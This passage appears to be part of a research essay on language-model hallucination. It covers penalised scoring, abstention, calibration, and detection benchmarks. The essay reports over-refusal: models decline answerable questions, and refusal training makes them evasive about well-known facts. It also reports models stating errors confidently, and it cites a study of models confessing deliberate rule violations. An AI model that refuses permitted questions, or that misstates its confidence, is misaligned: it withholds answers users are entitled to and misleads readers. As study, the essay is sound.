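In the usual form of the test, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so its lower score came from abstaining and not from knowing less. Its abstentions were also well chosen. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

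### Four models with and without a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues then asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. For the method, they picked a simple consistency check in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They tested the check on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were already a few months old.

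The results below are for prompts that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point.

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

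The researchers next added the scoring rule to each question, expressed as partial credit for abstaining. The table shows the score for L = 1, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions.

| | Not stated | Not stated, with check | Stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
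| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check improved every model's score whether or not the rule was stated, as long as errors counted against the model. A hidden penalty would therefore be enough to make a developer adopt the check. Stating the rule also raised every model's score, even without the check. For Grok 4, stating the rule in the prompt helped about as much as answering twice and comparing the answers.

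Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps when errors carry no penalty and the prompt says so, with gains of one or two points of accuracy. Because the model had been told never to abstain, they used a different procedure in which it chose the better of its two answers. The result supports their claim that accuracy and caution need not conflict under a stated rule, but it isn't evidence that the original check raises accuracy.

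They also tried L = 3 and L = 9. All four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. Without the check, each one scored below zero at both settings, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the model's attempted answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9, although the scoring rule in the prompt made answering worthwhile only above those rates. The models overestimated how often they were right.

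### The cost of abstaining

Higher penalties would reduce errors, but a model that abstains also withholds some right answers. Yona and colleagues estimate how many with a simulation. They generated confidence scores for 25,000 imaginary answers, 25% of them wrong. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but those of right and wrong answers overlapped, with an AUROC (a measure of how well the scores separate the two) of 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to discard about 28%.

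| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.71 | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.85 | 54% | 5% | 41% |

Even after these losses, about 12% of the answers the model still gives are wrong in the first case, and about 8% in the second. The loss of right answers becomes negligible (below 5%) only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

On realistic factual questions, most published methods fall short of that, at 0.70 to 0.85. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It works from repeated samples:

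1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "York" and "She was born in York" count as the same answer.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings:

entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln(share))

If all ten answers are York, the entropy is 0. If five are York, three are Leeds and two are Hull, it is 1.03, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The 0.79 average for repeated sampling comes from this method. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports 0.70 for semantic entropy with one small model on multi-step questions. Van Dijk's own method measures how narrowly a network's attention is concentrated on particular tokens. It scored about 0.84 on trivia and reached 0.95 for one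 model on maths problems, but it must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

A simulation can show that a well-calibrated model may still lose many right answers when it abstains. It can't show how many a particular model would lose, because that depends on how much the scores of its right and wrong answers overlap. Compared with guessing on every question, GPT-5-mini's usual behaviour removed 73% of its errors and lost 27% of its right answers. The simulated model would have lost more than 40% of its right answers for the same cut in errors. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B lost only about a tenth of its right answers on PopQA, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong.

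Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of a single point. Otherwise, a method may seem to reduce hallucination when it only makes the model abstain more. A real improvement keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

### Recognising ignorance without acting on it

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how good its doubt signal is, but several studies from 2026 suggest that models also make poor use of the signals they have.

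*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about more than 60,000 things that do not exist. A program built the names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. The researchers count every reply that does not abstain as a hallucination. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what its name meant.

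The gap was much wider for some other models. These are the rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented technical terms:

| | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 9% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

The second question presupposes that the term is real, and models often accept this even when they would have rejected the term if asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception for invented events, places and works, hallucinating about 29% of the time on both questions. Part of the gap may also come from models readily answering "no" to any question about an unfamiliar name, which takes less self-knowledge than the low rates suggest. The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

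All of these models are fairly old or small, and Jung and Gonen note that current assistants often avoid the mistake by searching the web and finding nothing. Of 64 abstentions the researchers read, 11 still contained a false claim about something related.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer or whose supplied text leaves the answer out. For each question, they compared the model's scores for two possible first tokens, the top-scoring one that opens an admission such as "I don't know" and the top-scoring one of any other kind. The difference predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

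It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers traced the decision in each network to a small share of the components they examined, typically about 5%. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

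Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination on such questions is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their most useful evidence is a small classifier that uses only these components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models. A classifier that used an equal number of other components did no better than the models, so training on labelled examples alone doesn't explain the result.

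The question in the paper's title is why models "hallucinate instead of abstaining", but these models also refused 32% of the questions they could have answered. The classifier cut that to 13%. The models used their signal poorly both when they answered and when they refused, and a stronger general push towards abstention would have made them refuse even more answerable questions.

This account seems to conflict with that of Yona and colleagues, who think models often lack the necessary information. They cite a 2025 study in which models trained to confess their own misbehaviour learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues argue that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. The two accounts mostly concern different errors, because Nguyen and colleagues studied questions with no available answer and explicitly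 excluded wrong answers to answerable ones. A model may well be able to detect that a question has no answer, but not that it has stored the wrong birthplace for someone.

For answerable questions, a third group trained models to abstain when their confidence was low. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured confidence as the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of its own answer. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to say "I'm not sure" where the measure was low and to keep its own answer elsewhere. The fine-tuning didn't require answers marked as right or wrong, and the results were about as good as with marked answers, with no statistically detectable difference for any model.

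The models abstained much more often, answering only 8% to 38% of the test questions. The table gives shares of all 700 questions, calculated from the published error rates assuming that the original models answered every question.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29% | 12% | 71% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 23% | 59% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% | 45% | 6% |
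| Qwen3-1.7B | 24% | 6% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 16% | 58% | 3% |

The training removed almost all the errors, but also 43% to 78% of the right answers. These real models lost a similar or larger share of right answers than the simulated ones, partly because the training removed more of their errors. The method also misses confident errors. In another count, which must come from a setting with far fewer abstentions, 36% of all items were wrong answers too confident for the signal to flag. The training even reinforces such answers, because it teaches the model to repeat whatever it was confident about.

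### Objections to stated penalties

The main weakness of the open rubric, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that stating the penalty makes the test conditions unusual. People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how bad a wrong answer would be. A model could do well on the test and still guess as before when a user asks about a drug dose without stating a penalty. They reply that testing at several penalties measures whether a model can adjust its caution at all. They accept that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure whether it judges the stakes correctly, but point out that someone would first have to decide how harmful each error is. Developers of specialised products could state the threshold in their own instructions to the model so that users would not have to, though the results at L = 3 and L = 9 suggest that the model would still answer too often.

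Yona and colleagues' argument leads to a different objection, that better incentives cannot give a model information it lacks. If a model's signal for telling its right answers from its wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.71, penalising errors only makes the model abstain more, so it gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This is true of a fixed model, but test scores also influence which models developers build. A penalty for errors rewards a better signal as well as more caution, whereas accuracy does not reward a better signal if the model answers every question.

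Another complaint is that the three grades, like SimpleQA's, treat a hedged error the same as a confident one. If a set of answers are each 60% likely to be right, a strict threshold discards them all, while hedging would let the reader see them with a warning. Kalai and colleagues call their three grades deliberately simple and, citing the BlenderBot study, want future tests to account for expressed doubt. They also defend abstention, since some users ignore warnings and are better off without the doubtful answer.

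The least tested part of the argument is its claim about cause and effect. The experiment showed that a change in scoring makes one method look better, but it did not include any developer who changed a benchmark and then trained a different model. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a small share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors. This fits the idea that developers respond to what tests reward, but Google may have had other reasons to make its model more cautious.

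## Why fewer errors and honest doubt are different goals

A developer can reduce the harm from a chatbot's mistakes by making it wrong less often, or by making its wording show which answers might be wrong. Researchers often call both "reducing hallucination", but there is a good argument that they are different goals:

1. Accuracy is a relation between a claim and the world. Well-placed doubt is a relation between a claim's wording and its chance of being right, or between the wording and the model's internal confidence.
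2. Either can change while the other stays the same.
3. Neither can replace the other.
4. So each needs its own measure.

A record of the match is enough to check whether van Dijk scored the goal against Argentina, but not whether "I think it was van Dijk" expresses the right amount of doubt. Judging the doubt requires knowing how often the model's "I think" answers are right, or how often it names van Dijk when asked again. A hedged answer that turns out to be right is not a mistake, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is not wrong if it rains.

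The BlenderBot experiment changed mostly the wording of answers, since accuracy hardly moved while the number of confident answers fell sharply. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares finished models by asking about entities from a knowledge graph and sorting the responses into those that match the entity's description, those that don't, and abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching response to 38.8% of the questions. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on only about 3%. The paper takes the equal scores to mean equally broad knowledge, but Llama may know slightly more, since it would probably have answered some more questions correctly if it had guessed instead of abstaining.

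Accuracy can also rise without changing how certain a model sounds. If a developer adds a search engine to a model that always sounds certain, the model will give more right answers but sound just as certain as before. Yona and colleagues warn that a low error rate may then reflect good search results rather than any ability to identify what information the model has stored. Users would discover the difference only when the search failed.

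A model with little knowledge can still be good at declining questions it can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline, while one with a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer. Shortly before AA-Omniscience's October 2026 update, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined nearly every question.

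Expressing doubt can't replace accuracy, because a hedge doesn't supply the right answer and some errors come with no internal doubt to express. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions that each model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They put the same questions in other prompts and collected the wrong answers, which therefore can't be due to missing knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, as measured inside the model rather than by its wording. A model whose wording matched its internal confidence would state those high-certainty errors without a hedge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some high-certainty errors recur across different settings, and that existing methods do little to prevent them.

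Research on honesty has a similar measurement problem. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many honesty tests measure accuracy instead. When they tested the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Their test concerns lying under pressure, so it is a parallel and not direct evidence about hedging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise separates dishonesty (stating what the system assesses to be false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood the system assesses to be true). It notes that researchers sometimes can't tell what a system assesses to be true, so they can't apply the definition of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) concludes that requiring honesty alone would probably not be enough, because an honest system could still systematically state falsehoods.

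### Four systems with a hundred answers each

Suppose four chatbots answer the same 100 questions. Each answer is either confident or begins with "I'm not sure, but I think".

| System | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Better informed | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Selective hedger | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 40 |
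| Uniform hedger | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The better-informed system makes the fewest errors, and the other three make 40 each. If only confident errors count, the uniform hedger ranks first with none, followed by the selective hedger with 5, the better-informed system with 20 and the baseline with 40.

Yet the uniform hedger may be giving the same answers as the baseline, with a few words added in front. Its hedged answers are right 60% of the time, the same as its overall accuracy, so a reader can't use the hedge to tell which answers are more likely to be right. The selective hedger's confident answers are right 90% of the time, and its hedged answers 30%. If each answer is classed only as confident or hedged, the selective hedger has an AUROC of 0.81 and the other three have 0.5, the same as chance. The uniform hedger could still be perfectly calibrated if readers took its hedge to mean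 a 60% chance of being right.

The difference matters to a reader who has time to check some of the answers. Suppose the reader starts with the hedged ones, chooses at random among answers with the same wording, and corrects every error found. On average, these errors remain:

| System | No checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Better informed | 20 | 16 | 10 |
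| Selective hedger | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| Uniform hedger | 40 | 32 | 20 |

The uniform hedger does no better than the baseline. The better-informed system is best for someone who checks few or no answers. The selective hedger catches up at 40 checks, when both have 12 errors left, and is better after that. So better accuracy and better-placed doubt help different readers, and a developer can't decide which is worth more without knowing how people will use the answers.

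A count of confident errors combines the two gains:

confident errors = all errors × share of errors stated confidently

This gives 20 × 100% = 20 for the better-informed system, 40 × 12.5% = 5 for the selective hedger and 40 × 0% = 0 for the uniform hedger. The count can fall because a system is better informed, hedges selectively or hedges everything. To tell these causes apart, a reader also needs the total number of errors and the number of hedged correct answers.

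### A system that is never wrong

Mielke and colleagues argue that doubt is more than a stopgap until systems become perfectly accurate, because some questions have no known answer and others depend on context that a chatbot can't have. OpenAI argues for the same reason that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large a model is and however well it can search.

This reply only partly works. If nobody knows the answer to a question, a system can say so accurately and with full confidence. If a user asks when the library opens without saying which library, the system should ask which one. Yona and colleagues point out that "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" express different kinds of uncertainty. Only the second is about the model's own memory, and a system that had stored every known fact would never have to say it.

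The objection is right that this kind of doubt would disappear in a perfect system, where confident wording would always be justified. But that doesn't make the goals the same. If a system gets 99% of its answers right, that figure doesn't help anyone find the other 1%. Current models are far from that accuracy on hard questions, and even the most accurate ones get only about two thirds of AA-Omniscience right.

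### Abstention

When a model says "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, it both avoids an error and expresses doubt. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Training a model to abstain well may therefore make the two goals look like one.

Abstention serves both goals, but it can only remove answers, whereas the better-informed system gained 20 right ones. If the selective hedger withheld its 50 hedged answers, its errors would fall from 40 to 5 and its right answers from 60 to 45. If the baseline withheld 50 answers, it would have to choose them at random, leaving about 30 right and 20 wrong. The uniform hedger would withhold everything. The benefit of abstention therefore depends on how well a system can identify its doubtful answers.

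A model can also abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of its questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. The paper recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. This would make a refusal more useful, as long as the model doesn't invent the source. Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts too, or less helpful with reasoning and code. They recommend testing for these side effects, which a test of only obscure questions would miss.

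### One internal signal for both goals

A more technical objection is that hedging, abstaining and correcting errors all require a model's internal state to differ in some way between right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues describe the view that models represent what is true, and that researchers only need better probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal numbers) to extract it. Such a probe might serve both goals.

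Simhi and colleagues provide some support for this. Steering the models' activations reduced errors by as much as 22% where the model had the right answer stored, but gave an improvement of less than 8% where it didn't. In the first case, information inside the model helped produce right answers. Their probes for high-certainty errors outperformed existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a well-learned falsehood would produce internal states much like those of a well-learned fact. Yona and colleagues, who doubt that a general internal signal of truth exists, cite studies in which reasoning models made more errors than other models but expressed their confidence better. They take this as a sign that the confidence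 signal is distinct from factual knowledge.

Even a perfect probe would only partly solve the problem of accuracy, though it would fully solve the problem of doubt. It would flag exactly the baseline's 40 wrong answers, so the system could hedge or withhold each one, and readers could trust all of its confident answers. But the system would still have only 60 right answers, unless the network stored the correct answers to some of the other 40 questions.

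### Competition for effort

Research on expressing doubt could also take effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues reply that the two kinds of work complement each other, and that companies already have strong incentives to build knowledgeable models. They accept that accuracy should come first in some areas, such as answering questions about images, where basic improvements are still possible.

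The two goals complement each other, but that doesn't settle how to divide a budget between them. Among the training methods for faithful uncertainty tested on Qwen3-8B, one greatly lowered the model's accuracy and another slightly raised it. OpenAI states that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, which would make doubt the easier goal. But the uniform hedger is also calibrated, with almost no effort and no benefit to readers. Selective doubt is harder, and researchers would have to put effort into ruling out shortcuts. Yona and colleagues note that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, for example, without drawing on its internal confidence.

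The objection is therefore reasonable as advice about what to work on first in a particular product. If a developer can remove most of a chatbot's errors by connecting it to a reliable database, that should probably come before any work on how it expresses doubt.

### If only confident errors count as hallucinations

Yona et al. and Kim et al. use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors, which raises a harder objection to separating the two goals. Yona et al. call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". On this narrow definition, adding hedges does reduce hallucination, so research on wording would seem to be research on hallucination.

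This is correct as a point about the word. Under this definition, the selective hedger hallucinates 5 times and the baseline 40 times, although both still give 40 wrong answers. The definition changes what "hallucination" counts, from all errors to only those stated confidently, so the count depends on both accuracy and wording.

Kim and colleagues prefer the narrow definition for two main reasons. Many older definitions required an error to be plausible, but nearly everything a current model writes sounds plausible, so the requirement now excludes very little. A confident error is also more dangerous, because the reader gets no cue to check it.

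Other researchers don't require a hallucination to be confident. Simhi and colleagues count every factually incorrect output as a hallucination and then sort the errors by certainty. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of the world that is observable to the user, which would include a hedged mistake. OpenAI uses both senses on one page. It first describes hallucination as a model confidently generating an untrue answer, but later treats the error rate on SimpleQA, which includes hedged mistakes, as the hallucination rate.

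Kim and colleagues' audit shows how divided the field is. They classified 91 papers by how each defines hallucination:

| Definition | Papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however worded | 36 (40%) |
| Confident or plausible error | 32 (35%) |
| Content unfaithful to a source | 19 (21%) |
| Inconsistency within a response | 4 (4%) |

Even papers that adopt the narrow definition often fail to apply it in their experiments. According to a count from the audit's tables, only 15 of those 32 papers distinguish hallucination from uncertainty or at least acknowledge a difference. Another 7 use signs of uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, and 10 treat all incorrect outputs alike. Similarly, nearly all the first authors surveyed favoured the distinction, but few had made it in their own work.

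### Testing errors by rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two types, according to whether the model can answer correctly when someone rephrases the question. They label each question as follows:

1. The model answers the question in its original wording. If the answer is right, there is no error to classify.
2. If it is wrong, the model answers 30 paraphrases that add no hints, under several instructions and sampling settings.
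3. If any of these answers is right, the error is a semantic illusion.
4. If none is right but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
5. If none is right and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

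The researchers used short trivia and SimpleQA questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors twice, first using only instructions that asked for an answer, and then after adding one that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Label | Only an answer requested | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
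| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

After one instruction was added, the models expressed uncertainty in place of most of their confabulations. Hallucinations in the narrow sense fell from 98% of errors to 68%, although the models had learned nothing new and the share of questions answered correctly under any condition rose by only two percentage points.

These labels, however, describe questions, not the replies a user would see. The reply to the original wording is the same in both columns. If a model confidently gives a wrong name but says "I don't know" under just one of the many other conditions, the question is labelled "expressed uncertainty", so the figure of 32% is not the share of errors that come with a warning. According to the appendix, a response also counts as uncertain only if it is an explicit refusal or has a confidence score of zero. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but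 maybe van Dijk" fits the paper's main definition of expressed uncertainty but may not have counted in practice, so the experiment is better evidence about abstention than about hedged answers.

Some of the semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. In a typical case, only 17% of Gemma's answers to the paraphrases were right, and 13% of Llama's. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would get at least one of 30 guesses right 79% of the time, if the guesses were independent. Luck is probably not the main explanation, since the number of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions levelled off as the researchers added paraphrases.

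They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on signs of uncertainty. The table shows the share of errors they missed and their average scores, where a higher score means a stronger signal of hallucination.

| | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an answer requested: score | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
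| Only an answer requested: missed | 23% | 34% | 36% |
| "I don't know" invited: score | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" invited: missed | 31% | 50% | 36% |

The detectors responded most strongly to expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure because they don't regard expressed uncertainty as hallucination. On the broad definition, it looks more like a success, because the model answered none of these questions correctly and its original reply may have been a confident error that a user would want flagged. The result still shows that a detector can score well overall while missing many errors stated without any expressed doubt, which readers are least likely to notice.

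The size of the gap is uncertain. Expressed uncertainty made up only 2% of the errors in the first condition, and confabulations only 4% in the second, so some of these averages are based on a small part of the data. The share of errors missed also varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 percentage points. The study also doesn't show whether the pattern holds for long answers or for larger, more recent models.

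The difference is larger for correcting errors. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but no more than about 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge did clearly better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. Even these often failed, perhaps because the added text didn't contain the missing fact. A model instructed to admit ignorance can thus relabel most confabulations as things it doesn't know, but correcting them usually takes new information.

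### What each definition hides

The narrow definition can leave false information uncounted. A medical chatbot that began every answer with "I'm not sure" would have a hallucination rate of zero, however bad its advice was. The definition is also harder to apply because someone has to judge the wording, which BlenderBot's annotators found much harder than judging correctness. It also suits some tasks better than others. If an article says Ann Petrie announced the closure of the Harwick library, and a summary says "perhaps Ann Mercer" did, the hedge doesn't make the summary any more faithful.

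Under the broad definition, the baseline and the selective hedger look the same because both have 40 errors. A developer who made a chatbot's hedges much more informative would see no change in its hallucination rate. Someone choosing between the two systems for a task where people can check the answers might pick the wrong one.

Researchers can avoid both problems without agreeing on what "hallucination" means. Kim and colleagues recommend separate figures for confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty. For most purposes, a simpler table would be enough, with right and wrong answers each split into confident and hedged, and abstentions counted separately. Readers could use it to calculate the rate under either definition and to see how many right answers were needlessly hedged. If a developer reports only a drop in confident errors, readers can't tell whether the chatbot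 has become more accurate or has just started to hedge everything.
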